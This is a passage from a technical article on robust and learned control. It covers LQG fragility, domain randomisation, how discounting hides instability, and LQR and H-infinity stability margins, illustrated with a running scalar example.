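W(1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²).

Doubling W doubles this cost for every stabilising gain, so the best gain stays at 0.79 even if the policy is trained with more noise.

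In Doyle's plant, the noise does change the controller, but in a way that reduces the stability margin. If the disturbance is strong compared with the sensor noise, the optimal filter corrects its estimates quickly, which means a larger d.

A gain error adds a disturbance of (m − 1)u inside the loop. This disturbance grows with the controller's command u, so the two can sustain each other, as in the small-gain theorem.

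### Training with random actuator gains

As a remedy, Venkataraman and Seiler propose including model error in the training. They multiply the policy's commands by 1 + δ and draw a new δ uniformly from a range around zero for each collection of data. The policy therefore has to earn a good average return over all these plants. For Doyle's plant, they tried ranges of ±10, ±20, ±30 and ±40%, with 20 searches at each level. The disk margin and the cost both rose with the range. Because the disk margin also allows for phase errors, the benefit extended beyond the gain errors used in training.

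In the running example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and the engineer trains only with b = 1. The best gain is 0.79, with an average cost of 1.95. If the real plant has b = 0.25, this gain gives a factor of 1.002, so the state grows without limit and the average cost is infinite.

Now suppose that b is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1 in training. Any gain that leaves either plant unstable has an infinite average cost, so the best gain must stabilise both. That gain is 1.45. On the plant with b = 1, its cost is 3.31, about 70% more than with the old gain. It also tolerates b only up to 1.52, while the old gain tolerated b up to 2.77. Random training protects against the errors that the engineer includes, but it can reduce the tolerance to other errors.

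Venkataraman and Seiler do not prove that their method achieves any particular margin, and leave the theory to future work. They also consider changing the reward. Reducing the penalty on the state improves the margins in Doyle's example, but they warn that the right change can be hard to find or counterintuitive in a more complex problem. The range of δ is easier to interpret because it refers directly to the error the engineer is worried about.

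### Is the example special?

The controller with the best expected return is close to instability in one respect, because it tolerates only small changes in m, whatever values of q and σ the engineer chooses. Both f and d are at least 4, so the tolerated rise in m can never exceed 1/16, or 6.25%. Doyle's second condition limits the tolerated fall to 12.5%, and the full stability test lowers that limit to less than 10%. These margins are too small for a real machine.

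The plant is not especially hard to control. A conventional PID controller, which responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, can stabilise it for every m above a third, with a phase margin of 46 degrees. The trouble comes largely from assuming that the disturbance w always pushes both states equally. The optimal filter therefore corrects both estimates equally, but a gain error pushes only x₂.

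In many machines the disturbance enters at the same place as the command, as when a gust and a motor both act as forces on the same body. If w acts only on x₂ and q = 1, increasing its assumed intensity improves the margins enormously:

| Assumed intensity σ | Values of m for which the loop is stable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 |
| 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 |

The last row almost matches the LQR controller with both states measured, which is stable for every m above 0.47. In this technique, called loop transfer recovery, engineers add fictitious noise at the plant's input when they calculate the filter, and increase it until the loop behaves almost as if the sensors measured the whole state. It works because a gain error also acts at the input. A filter calculated for strong noise there relies less on its prediction of what each command will do and more on the measurements.

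So more noise can either help or harm, depending on where it enters. An engineer who knows this can choose the noise model accordingly, but a bad choice does not show up in the expected return. The technique also makes the filter suboptimal for the actual noise, and it does not work in general for plants that first respond in the wrong direction. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) describes such plants as fragile under any controller.

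Lee and colleagues say their version of Doyle's example is contrived and has no immediate physical application. But they report similar sensitivity in plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. They also construct a variant in which the plant is stable on its own, so the fragility does not depend on an unstable plant.

Their main result is a lower limit on how far a learned controller's cost will exceed the optimum. It holds for any algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear controller, once there is enough data. Let r be both the variance of the sensor noise and the weight on control effort. In their version of Doyle's plant, as r approaches zero, the optimal cost approaches a constant, but the data needed for a given excess cost grows in proportion to r^(−3/2). If r falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs 1,000 times as much data. Better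 sensors can therefore make learning harder, because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive and depends more heavily on the exact actuator gain.

More data helps only if the model has the right form. In another variant, the engineer fixes one actuator gain at a value that is wrong by ε and estimates the rest from data. The excess cost then stays proportional to ε²r^(−3/2) no matter how long the experiment runs.

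LQG is still a standard of comparison for learned controllers. *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) aims to train one neural network to reproduce the LQG controllers of many plants, and notes that these controllers have no guaranteed robustness margins. A network that copied a fragile controller closely enough would also be fragile.

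### What recent theory proves about random training

Roboticists call the general form of this remedy domain randomisation. They train a policy on many simulated plants with randomly drawn parameters, such as mass, length and friction, and maximise its average return. Since 2025, several groups have analysed the method for linear plants with quadratic costs.

The infinite cost in the running example links average cost to stability. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, note that a controller's average cost is infinite if it fails to stabilise a set of plants with nonzero probability. Minimising the average therefore also requires the controller to stabilise, with high probability, a plant drawn from the chosen distribution, which helps with the real plant only if the distribution covers it.

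They compare random training with two other ways of using a model estimated from experiments. One treats the estimate as exact, and the other optimises for the worst plant in a set around it. With plenty of data, random training over a suitably shrinking set and treating the estimate as exact both achieve the best possible rate of improvement. The worst-case method can be too cautious in the long run, but it can stabilise the real plant with a coarser estimate, so it needs less data at first.

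A finite average cost is useful only if a search can find a controller that achieves it. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) proves that a gradient search finds a controller that stabilises every sampled plant if the plants are similar enough. The search can start from a controller that stabilises none of them, because it begins with a small discount factor, for which even an unstable loop can have a finite cost. It then raises the factor to 1 in stages.

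"Sufficiently alike" is a severe condition. Their formula requires the plants to differ by no more than

1/(500,000 × β × P^(11/2)),

where P is the optimal average cost with unit noise and β is the size of the input gain, or 1 if that is larger. In the running example P is 1.95 and β is 1, so the values of a may differ by only about 0.00000005. Yet the single gain 0.79 stabilises every a from −0.2 to 1.79. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is stronger than they would like. In their experiments they varied the mass and length of a pendulum by 25% in each direction and the search still worked. They found no case in which large differences between plants made it fail, except where no single controller could stabilise them all.

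Other proofs concern what happens during the search. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) shows that if the first controller stabilises every plant in a small enough set and its cost is not too far from the best, exact gradient steps of the right size preserve that property. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and a bad estimate could push the controller out of the stable region. The paper also derives how accurate the estimates must be to prevent this when the algorithm draws new plants at every step, which is closer to what roboticists do.

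In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) use a different algorithm that takes a shortened step towards each improved controller. They prove that if the starting controller stabilises all the sampled plants, there is always a step short enough to keep them stable. The proof covers only the sampled plants, of which there were 50 in their pendulum test, and doesn't automatically extend to the plants between them.

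Sometimes no fixed gain stabilises every plant. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the form of the running plant, with b = 1 and a equal to either 1.1 or −1.1. The gain k must be between 0.1 and 2.1 for the first plant and between −2.1 and −0.1 for the second, so no k stabilises both. But a controller that remembers one earlier state can stabilise both with the command u(t) = −0.21 x(t−1). Deviations then eventually shrink by about 15% per step. The paper also extends the convergence proof to controllers with memory, again only for plants that are close together, which excludes this example.

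All these proofs assume that the sensors measure the whole state without error. Doyle's plant has one noisy sensor for two states, so none of the proofs shows that random training will succeed there, and Venkataraman and Seiler's remedy is still supported only by experiments. The proofs also evaluate the final controller by its undiscounted average cost over unlimited time, so an unstable plant has infinite cost. Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, and with discounting an unstable plant can have a finite cost.

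## Can a policy be optimal, even in the worst case, and still be unstable?

Yes, because the optimal policy can let the state grow forever on every plant in the uncertainty set if the return discounts later rewards heavily enough. Rudolf Kalman complained in 1960 that engineers often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that an optimally controlled system must be stable, as Song, Slotine and Pham recall in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022).

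### How discounting hides growth

Suppose the closed loop multiplies the state by f at every step. If the cost is quadratic, the cost of step t is proportional to f^(2t), and discounting multiplies it by γ^t. The total is a geometric series with ratio γf², so it is finite whenever

f < 1/√γ.

Stability requires f < 1. If f lies between 1 and 1/√γ, the state grows without bound but its total discounted cost is finite. For γ = 0.99, the upper limit on f is about 1.005, so the state can grow by almost 0.5% per step, or by a factor of about 150 in 1,000 steps. For γ = 0.999, the same growth takes 10,000 steps.

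Rescaling the state shows the same thing. If z(t) = γ^(t/2) x(t), the discounted cost of x equals the undiscounted cost of z, and z grows more slowly than x by a factor of √γ per step. Discounted optimisation therefore designs a controller for a plant that is easier to stabilise than the real one. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves the continuous-time version of this equivalence.

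A finite cost only makes growth affordable. Whether the optimal policy lets the state grow depends on how much it would cost to stop it. Take the running example, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, but make effort expensive, with a cost of x² + 20u² per step and γ = 0.6. A gain of k then has a total cost of

(1 + 20k²)/(1 − 0.6(1.2 − k)²) × x(0)².

The minimum is about 4.27 x(0)², at k = 0.136. The closed-loop factor is 1.2 − 0.136 = 1.064, so the lean grows by 6.4% per step and is about 480 times its starting size after a hundred steps. This growth has little effect on the discounted cost, because the first ten steps make up 98% of the total and the lean less than doubles over those steps.

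The plant is stable only if the gain is above 0.2, and the cost is then at least 4.5 x(0)². The optimal policy reduces this cost by about 5% by letting the state diverge.

### The worst case does not help

Suppose that a can be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25. With k = 0.136, the cost is highest at a = 1.25, where it is about 5.36 x(0)². A theorem that this policy's return is at least −5.36 x(0)² for every plant in the set would be correct, but every plant would still diverge because the closed-loop factor ranges from 1.014 to 1.114.

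That policy is not quite optimal for the worst case on this set. The optimal gain is 0.170, which stabilises only the plants with a below 1.17. On a narrower set, with a from 1.18 to 1.22, the worst-case optimal policy stabilises none of the plants. Its gain is 0.149, its cost is at most 4.63 x(0)², and the state grows by between 3% and 7% per step. No other policy has a better worst case, even one that is nonlinear or has memory, because none can do better on the plant with a = 1.22. Solving this robust Markov decision process exactly would therefore give a correct bound and an optimal policy that leaves every plant in the set unstable.

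A discount factor of 0.6 is unusually low, but the effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a time step. For example, suppose a plant's state grows at a rate of 0.5 per second and its controller acts a hundred times a second, so that a is about 1.005 and b about 0.01 in each step. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of x² + 10u², the optimal gain is 0.31, but stability requires a gain above 0.5, so the state still doubles about every 3.7 seconds under the optimal controller. At a hundred steps per second, γ = 0.99 reduces the weight of a cost five seconds ahead to less than 1%.

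### An optimal controller that destabilises a stable plant

Discounting can also do damage where no control was necessary. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give this example:

x₁(t+1) = −0.97 x₁(t) + 2u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 3.88 x₁(t) + 0.97 x₂(t) − u(t)

with a cost of 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u² per step. If the controller does nothing, both states die out. Under the optimal policy, they grow for every γ between 0.02 and 0.12.

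The equations suggest why. A push that lowers x₂ by 1 also raises x₁ by 2, which adds about 7.8 to x₂ one step later. With γ = 0.05, that later step counts a twentieth as much as the one before it, so the push can look worthwhile. For γ below 0.02, the optimal controller hardly acts, and the plant settles on its own. Above 0.12, the later consequences carry enough weight to make the optimal loop stable again. So raising the discount factor does not always move a loop towards stability.

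An engineer who knows the plant's equations can easily check whether any motion grows by computing the loop's eigenvalues. A learning algorithm may have only an estimate of the optimal cost V(x) from each state x, so researchers look for tests based on V. They usually check whether V is a Lyapunov function, meaning a function of the state that is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If such a function exists, the loop is stable.

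The optimal cost satisfies V(x) = ℓ + γV(x′), where ℓ is the cost of the current step and x′ is the next state. Rearranging this shows that V falls exactly when

ℓ > (1 − γ)V(x).

With γ = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so any positive cost makes V fall. In the running example with γ = 0.6, ℓ is 1.37x² and the right-hand side is 1.71x², so V rises.

With several state variables this test is too strict, since V can rise for a step or two in a loop that settles in the end. De Brusse and colleagues compare it with two tests of their own on the two-state plant:

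| Test | Values of γ for which it shows stability |
|---|---|
| Older condition: V falls at every step | 0.97 to 1 |
| New sufficient condition | 0.30 to 1 |
| Exact test | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

The new sufficient condition does not require V to decrease. Its proof assumes that some motion does not shrink and derives a contradiction. The exact test adds to V a quadratic correction, which may be negative in some directions, and checks whether the sum is a Lyapunov function. This test gives the right answer for every γ, but like the eigenvalue check, it uses the closed-loop equations.

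De Brusse and colleagues also design replacements for an unstable optimal policy, for cases where the task fixes γ. One method minimises an upper limit on the discounted cost from a given starting state, subject to a stability condition. Another looks for a stabilising gain as close as possible to the optimal one. Both are convex optimisation problems. On the two-state plant, the second method's cost was less than 0.1% above the optimum for every γ, while the first method's was up to 30% above it. A third method shortens its steps to preserve stability, as Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie's does, and never raises the cost.

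Requiring stability therefore barely raised the cost in their example, but a stable gain close to an unstable optimum may have a very small stability margin. In the running example, the stabilising gains with the lowest cost are just above 0.2. A gain of 0.21 has a cost 7% above the optimum and stabilises the plant only if a is below 1.21.

### Raising the discount factor

Defenders of discounted optimisation can reply that the problem disappears if γ is close enough to 1. For linear plants with quadratic costs this is a theorem, which Romain Postoyan and colleagues published in 2017. In the running example with the cost x² + 20u², the optimal policy is stable for every γ above 0.69:

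| γ | Optimal gain | Closed-loop factor | Optimal cost | Cost at the edge of stability (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 1.064 | 4.27 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.208 | 0.992 | 5.99 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.832 | 9.84 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.432 | 0.768 | 11.4 | 180 |

Costs are multiples of x(0)². At γ = 0.7 the loop is stable, but it would become unstable if a rose by less than 1%. At γ = 0.99 even a gain on the edge of stability has sixteen times the optimal cost, so a learning algorithm could miss the optimum by a wide margin and still find a stabilizing gain. Distance from the optimum therefore matters much more for stability when γ is near the threshold.

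The theorem assumes that some controller can stabilise the plant and that the cost depends on every motion that can grow. If the cost in the running example were only u², the best policy would be to do nothing, whatever the discount factor. A drone whose reward depends on its altitude but not its horizontal position could drift away for the same reason.

The engineer also has to know how close to 1 γ must be, and that threshold depends on the plant and the cost. Changing only the cost, from x² + 20u² to x² + u², lowers the threshold from 0.69 to 0.16. Formulas that guarantee stability without solving the discounted problem tend to overestimate this threshold. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) use the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with a cost of x² + u², for which the true threshold is 1/3. The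 2017 condition requires γ above 0.809. Long and colleagues relax it by letting the Lyapunov function rise temporarily, as long as a weighted average of its values over the next few steps is below its current value. Averaging over two steps lowers the requirement to 0.623, and averaging over more steps brings it closer to 1/3.

These thresholds assume an exact model. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, prove a condition that also covers model error and controllers that plan only N steps ahead. Let B be a number such that the optimal undiscounted cost from any state is at most B times the penalty on that state in a single step. The real loop is stable if

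B(1 − γ) + B²e^(−N/B) + (a term that grows with the mismatch) < 1.

The condition thus limits the combined effect of discounting, a short horizon and model error. For the running example with x² + 20u², B is 11.5. With a perfect model and unlimited horizon, the condition requires γ above 0.91, though 0.69 is enough for stability.

Discounting can also help in this formula, because errors in predicting distant states matter less and the mismatch term shrinks. For a simulated inverted pendulum with B = 9.6, a discount factor of 0.95 used up 0.48 of the budget but reduced the mismatch term enough for the guarantee to cover a larger model error than with γ = 1. The errors were tiny, with an actual mismatch of about 1.5 millionths of the combined size of the state and command. Moldenhauer and colleagues call their bounds fairly conservative.

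Some algorithms, such as the gradient search of Fujinami and colleagues, reach a stabilising controller by raising γ in stages. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) takes the same approach and finds that the search can start from a controller that does nothing if the initial γ is below 1/ρ², where ρ is the growth factor of the plant's fastest motion. For the running example, that limit is 0.69. Stopping early could leave a controller that is good for the discounted problem but unstable. Casas and Kunisch note in *Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Discount Factors* (2026) that research on stabilisation normally leaves out discounting.

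### Several solutions to one equation

Many learning algorithms minimise the cost indirectly, by training a network to satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the value of the next. With finitely many states and γ below 1, that equation has a single solution. You et al. show that it can have many when states are continuous. For a linear plant with n state variables and no discounting, there are typically at least as many solutions as ways to choose n items from 2n, which is 6 for two variables and 184,756 for ten. Only one of these solutions gives a stable loop. With discounting, at most one does.

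The running example has two solutions of the form V(x) = Px². For γ = 0.6 and x² + 20u², the equation becomes

0.6P² + 2.12P − 20 = 0,

so P is 4.27 or −7.80. The positive root is the true optimal cost, with its closed-loop factor of 1.064. The negative root gives a factor of 1.567. Neither policy is stable. For γ = 0.9 the positive root does give a stable loop and the negative one does not.

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so a person would discard the second root, but a generic network is not restricted to nonnegative values. You et al. trained one on a two-state linear plant until its mean squared error in the Bellman equation was below 0.0001. It had converged to an unstable solution, and its policy drove the state away from the target. The solution it reached depended strongly on its random initial weights.

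This failure differs from the ones above because the unstable policy is not optimal. Its real cost is far higher than the network predicts, so a small Bellman error is not enough to support a bound on return, let alone stability. In tests by You and colleagues, using a network whose output is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else fixed the problem. On a simulated drone and a pole on a cart, both kinds of network reached a small error, but only the restricted one consistently produced stable loops. Their proof that a positive solution is stable applies without discounting, and the example with γ = 0.6 shows why it cannot extend to every discount factor.

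### When noise never stops

If random disturbances keep arriving, the state never settles, and the undiscounted total cost is usually infinite for every policy. In such systems, a discount factor γ near 1 can guarantee a property weaker than stability. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves that if γ is close enough to 1, the state under a near-optimal policy enters a region around the target within a certain time, with any chosen probability below 1. The required γ depends on the starting state and on that probability. The region is larger if the noise is stronger or the policy is further from optimal.

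In an example from earlier work, a robot walking on randomly rough ground will eventually fall, but until then it keeps returning to its walking postures. The running example behaves like this if the push cannot exceed 1 and the noise has no upper limit. A controller can keep bringing the lean back towards zero for a long time, but eventually a run of large disturbances carries it past 5, the point of no return. Under the theorem, such failures are rare over any given period but still possible. The theorem needs assumptions much like those for linear plants: it must be possible to tell from the cost when the state is large, and the difference in optimal cost between any two starting states must stay bounded as γ approaches 1. With some continuity conditions, the result still holds when there are small errors in the model, the measurements and the commands.

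### Short horizons, capped rewards and early endings

Even without discounting, a return that covers only a fixed number of steps can fail to reveal instability, because the total cost is finite however fast the state grows. Suppose a controller for the running example repeatedly minimises the undiscounted cost x² + 20u² over the current step and the next two. Its gain is 0.127, and the lean grows by 7% per step. Extending the horizon by one step raises the gain to 0.202, which is just enough for stability. The condition of Moldenhauer and Worthmann, with B = 11.5, would guarantee stability only for horizons of at least 57 steps.

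A floor on the reward limits the penalty for large errors. Suppose each step earns 1 − x², where x is the lean, but never less than zero, and γ = 0.95. A controller that lets a lean of 0.001 grow by 5% per step earns 19.97 out of a possible 20. The lean passes 1 after 142 steps and the controller earns nothing from then on, but by then discounting has made the loss negligible. Without the floor, the return would be minus infinity, because at γ = 0.95 the discounted sum stays finite only if the lean grows by less than 2.6% per step.

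Simulators often end a run once the machine leaves its permitted range. If every step adds cost, a controller can lower its total by ending the run early. In the running example with the undiscounted cost x² + u², suppose a run ends when the lean passes 10. From a lean of 9, the best stabilising controller has a total cost of about 158. Doing nothing has a cost of only 81, because the next lean is 10.8 and the run ends. Even from a lean of 7, pushing outwards to end the run has a lower cost than recovery, about 52 compared with 96. A penalty of 196 for leaving the range would remove this incentive, since recovery from any permitted lean has a lower cost than that.

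### Drift and oscillation in a trained policy

Song, Slotine and Pham looked for instability in a policy that seemed to have learned its task well. The policy controlled a simulated robot that had to press a peg against a surface at a chosen position with a chosen force. The surface's shape and stiffness varied at random from run to run, and the stiffest surface was about thirty times as stiff as the softest. A simple controller that pushes in proportion to the error can do this task without oscillating or drifting.

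Song and colleagues trained neural-network policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, on 8-second runs, about four times as long as the peg needed to reach its goal. The reward penalised sudden changes of command to discourage oscillation, and the network received the accumulated error as an extra input to discourage drift. They then tested the policies on 16-second runs and counted the runs that ended with a large error.

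The share of test runs that ended with a combined position and force error above 0.2 rose from 0.06% after 5,000 training episodes to 0.85% after 9,000, although the learning curve looked stable throughout. Most of the runs with the largest errors were oscillating, and a fair number were drifting. The share of runs with errors above 0.4 stayed at zero with a stability constraint on the policy, but rose to just under 0.5% without one. The average return was also somewhat better with the constraint, at about −70 compared with −100.

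Song and colleagues attribute the drift to the finite length of the training runs. A network can hold the peg near its goal for 8 seconds even if the loop's resting point is elsewhere, and the return does not penalise what happens afterwards. The discount factor may also have contributed. They used γ = 0.99 at 500 steps per second, so an error one second after a command had less than 1% of its full weight when that command was evaluated.

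Song and colleagues then tested the policies from episode 5,000 on altered plants, with some parameters shifted by up to 50% and the stiffness by up to 100%. Most runs of the unconstrained policy missed the required accuracy, with force errors of up to about 2.5. The constrained policy mostly kept its accuracy, and its worst 8 of 8,000 runs had force errors of about 0.14. This is one simulated task, and they leave open how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

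## When does one guarantee imply the other?

An upper bound on total cost implies stability if later costs are not discounted and the cost penalises every state. Conversely, stability implies a finite cost for each linear plant, but a set of plants may have no single bound that covers them all. A third kind of certificate proves both stability and a cost bound in one calculation.

### From finite cost to stability

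Suppose that each step costs at least q|x|², where q is a positive number and |x| is the length of the state vector, and that the total cost over unlimited time is at most C. Then

q(|x(0)|² + |x(1)|² + |x(2)|² + …) ≤ C.

A sum of nonnegative terms can stay finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the state must go to zero. If C is also proportional to |x(0)|², the state never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting size, so a small disturbance moves the state only a little. Convergence to zero and this bound together amount to stability.

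A bound that holds for every plant in a set therefore implies robust stability over that set, and it also gives a decay rate. In the running example, the squared states add up to x(0)²/(1 − f²), where f is the closed-loop factor. If this sum is at most 4x(0)² on every plant, then f² is at most 0.75 and the lean shrinks by at least 13% per step.

The argument also holds for a cost averaged over runs. A total cost with a finite mean is finite with probability one, so the state goes to zero in almost every run. But for a finite average to guarantee stability, the starting states must vary in every direction. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of the problem. If one state variable starts at zero in every run and nothing disturbs it, the average cost can be finite even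 if that variable would grow once disturbed.

The link also helps a search for a better controller. With a cost of x² + u² per step and x(0) = 1, the running example's total cost is 5.7 at k = 0.3, 52 at k = 0.21 and 520 at k = 0.201. It becomes infinite at k = 0.2, the edge of stability. Hu and colleagues explain that the LQR cost always rises like this near the edge and so acts as a barrier. A search that starts from a stabilising gain and takes small enough steps along the exact gradient lowers the cost each time, so it cannot cross the edge.

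None of this works with discounting, which can keep the cost finite while the state grows.

### The stability margins of LQR

Finite cost proves stability but gives little information about how much model error the loop tolerates. Knowing that the controller is LQR-optimal gives much more. For a continuous-time plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu with one command u, the LQR controller minimises the integral of xᵀQx + ru², where the matrix Q sets the penalty on the state and r sets the penalty on effort. Let V(x) be the lowest cost achievable from state x, and let u = −Kx be the optimal command.

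Under the optimal command, V falls exactly as fast as cost accumulates. Any other command wastes something. The waste is quadratic in u, its leading coefficient is r, and it is zero at u = −Kx, so

xᵀQx + ru² + dV/dt = r(u + Kx)².

Now cut the loop at the command and send in a sine wave u, with the state following at the same frequency. After a full cycle V is back at its starting value, so dV/dt averages zero. The signal Kx that comes back is the loop response L times u. Averaging both sides over a cycle therefore gives

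r|1 + L|² × (average of u²) = r × (average of u²) + (average of xᵀQx).

The last term cannot be negative, so |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency. Engineers call 1 + L the return difference and this result Kalman's inequality. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derives it algebraically from the equation for the optimal gain.

The inequality means that L stays at least 1 away from the point −1, so the peak sensitivity M is at most 1. Putting M = 1 into the earlier formulas gives the classical LQR margins. The loop stays stable if its gain alone is multiplied by any factor above one half, or if its phase alone shifts by less than 60 degrees.

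A peak sensitivity of 1 on an unstable plant does not contradict the Bode integral, because the gain of an LQR loop falls only in proportion to 1/ω at high frequencies, which is too slow for the integral to apply. A real actuator cannot maintain that much gain at high frequencies.

In *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems*, Lavretsky and Krstic (2026) design controllers for wing rock, a rolling oscillation that affects delta-winged aircraft flying slowly at a high angle of attack. They use a model of an F-16 at a 30-degree angle of attack. Their controller combines LQR with an observer that estimates how swirling air disturbs the sideslip. In their simplified model, the observer doesn't change the loop response at the control surfaces, so the LQR margins still hold.

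Backstepping, a different design method, had equally large margins at the control surfaces in the flight condition tested, but engineers would have to check them again at every other condition, whereas the LQR margins are guaranteed at each one. With actuator dynamics included, a version of the LQR controller that tracks roll commands tolerated gains from 0.52 to 14 times nominal, or phase shifts of 55 degrees, in both control channels at once, which is close to the theoretical guarantee.

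### Where the LQR margins stop

The margins cover errors that multiply the command. Errors elsewhere in the plant can be far more dangerous, and Zhang and Fu (1996), in *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators*, warn that an LQR loop may have a very small margin to changes in the gain or phase of the plant itself. Doyle's two-state plant shows how. With exact measurements of both states and f = 10, the loop tolerated large errors in actuator gain. But let the first equation be dx₁/dt = x₁ + cx₂, where the model takes c to be 1. The loop is stable only if

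c > 1 − 1/f = 0.9,

so a 10% fall in the coupling between the states destabilises it. For larger f the tolerated fall is smaller still.

With several commands, the stability margins depend on how the cost function penalises effort. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (Kashyap and Lessard, 2023) reviews a result that each channel has the full margins even when the others change too, as long as the cost function penalises each command separately. For the spinning body from the section on stability margins, a cost of p² + q² + u₁² + u₂² gives the LQR commands u₁ = −p and u₂ = −q, which leave the coupling in place instead of cancelling it. Deviations die out at the same rate as before, but the loop is now stable for every pair of positive torque gains, whereas 10% errors were enough to destabilise the cancelling controller. If the cost function contains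 products of different commands, however, an arbitrarily small error in one channel can destabilise some loops.

The guarantee also holds only for the unrestricted optimum. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) looks for the best linear controller among those that keep the state inside a safe region. That controller still solves an LQR problem, but for a modified plant, so the standard margins don't apply to the real plant and the paper uses a separate design to certify margins. Replacing full state measurements with an estimator removes the guarantee altogether, as Doyle's LQG example showed.

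Discrete time shrinks the margins as well. The controller now holds each command for a whole step, and a large enough gain must overshoot, so no upper gain margin can be infinite if the command affects the state one step later with nothing else to offset it. In the identity above, the coefficient on the right grows from r to r + BᵀPB, where V(x) = xᵀPx, and the inequality becomes

|1 + L|² ≥ r/(r + BᵀPB).

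For the running example with a cost of x² + u², P is 1.95 and the optimal gain is 0.79. The inequality keeps L at least 0.58 away from −1, which guarantees stability for gains from 0.63 to 2.39 times nominal, or for phase shifts of up to 34 degrees. The true limits are 0.25 to 2.77 times nominal for gain and 56 degrees for phase. *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator* (Shaked, 1986) derives guaranteed margins for the general case from the plant's matrices.

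Faster sampling recovers most of the lost margin. If the controller acts ten times as often on the same physical plant, with the same cost per unit of time, the guaranteed distance from −1 rises to 0.95 and the guaranteed phase margin to 56 degrees.

### From stability to a cost bound

A stable linear plant has a finite quadratic cost from every starting state, because its deviations shrink exponentially. *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR* (2026) gives the standard way to compute this cost, which is to solve a linear equation for the cost matrix. A stable nonlinear plant can have an infinite cost. If dx/dt = −x³, a state that starts at 1 follows 1/√(1 + 2t), which goes to zero so slowly that the integral of x² is infinite.

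Stability alone does not guarantee a common bound on the sum of squared states for a set of plants. With k = 0.7 and a = 1.2, the running example is stable for every b between 0.286 and 3.143, so the same certificate covers all these plants. But the sum is 1.33x(0)² at b = 1, about 250x(0)² at b = 3.14, and about 830x(0)² at b = 3.142, and it grows without limit as b approaches the upper end of that range.

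One fix is to keep the set of plants away from the stability boundary. If b lies between 0.5 and 2.5, endpoints included, the worst plant has b = 0.5, and the sum is at most 3.6x(0)². This works in general because the cost varies continuously with the plant's parameters as long as the loop is stable, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a largest value. The argument requires a finite number of fixed parameters, so it does not cover unmodelled dynamics or parameters that change over time.

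A robust-performance bound covers those too. Suppose the gain from disturbance to state is at most g on every plant in the set. A single push of size x(0) one step earlier would have produced the starting lean x(0). That push has energy x(0)², so the squared states add up to at most g²x(0)². The earlier combined μ test showed that g is 4 in the running example when the error in a is smaller than 0.25, so the sum is at most 16x(0)². If a is constant, the true worst case is only 2.3x(0)².

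The gain bound also limits the long-run average of x² under steady noise. Random noise that is independent from step to step has equal energy at all frequencies, and the loop amplifies no frequency by more than g, so this average is at most g² times the noise variance.

### H-infinity control as a game

Training against stronger random noise did not make the LQG controller more robust. H-infinity control replaces the noise with an adversarial disturbance, which can take any form, including one that depends on the state and the command.

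Add a disturbance w to the running example, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and start from rest. The controller tries to lower the score

Σ (x² + u² − η²w²)

and the opponent tries to raise it. The number η (eta) sets the price that the opponent pays for disturbance energy. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. If the controller can keep the score at or below zero against every disturbance, then

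Σ (x² + u²) ≤ η² Σ w²,

which says that the gain from the disturbance to the pair (x, u) is at most η. A worst-case cost bound of this form is thus a bound on the H-infinity norm.

To solve the game, let Px² be its value from state x, which must satisfy

Px² = min over u, max over w of [x² + u² − η²w² + P(1.2x + u + w)²].

For η = 2, P is 2.19. The controller plays u = −1.00x, and the opponent's best reply is w = 0.25x, which pushes in the direction of the lean. Below η = 1.56, the game has no finite value because the opponent can make the score arbitrarily high.

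Robust stability follows from the small-gain theorem. If the true values of a and b differ from the model by δ and ε, the error acts as a disturbance w = δx + εu. Its gain from (x, u) to w is at most √(δ² + ε²), so the loop is stable whenever this is below 1/η. Three controllers show what the extra tolerance costs:

| Controller | Gain k | Average cost with unit noise | Gain from w to (x, u) | Tolerated size of √(δ² + ε²) |
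|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.79 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.46 |
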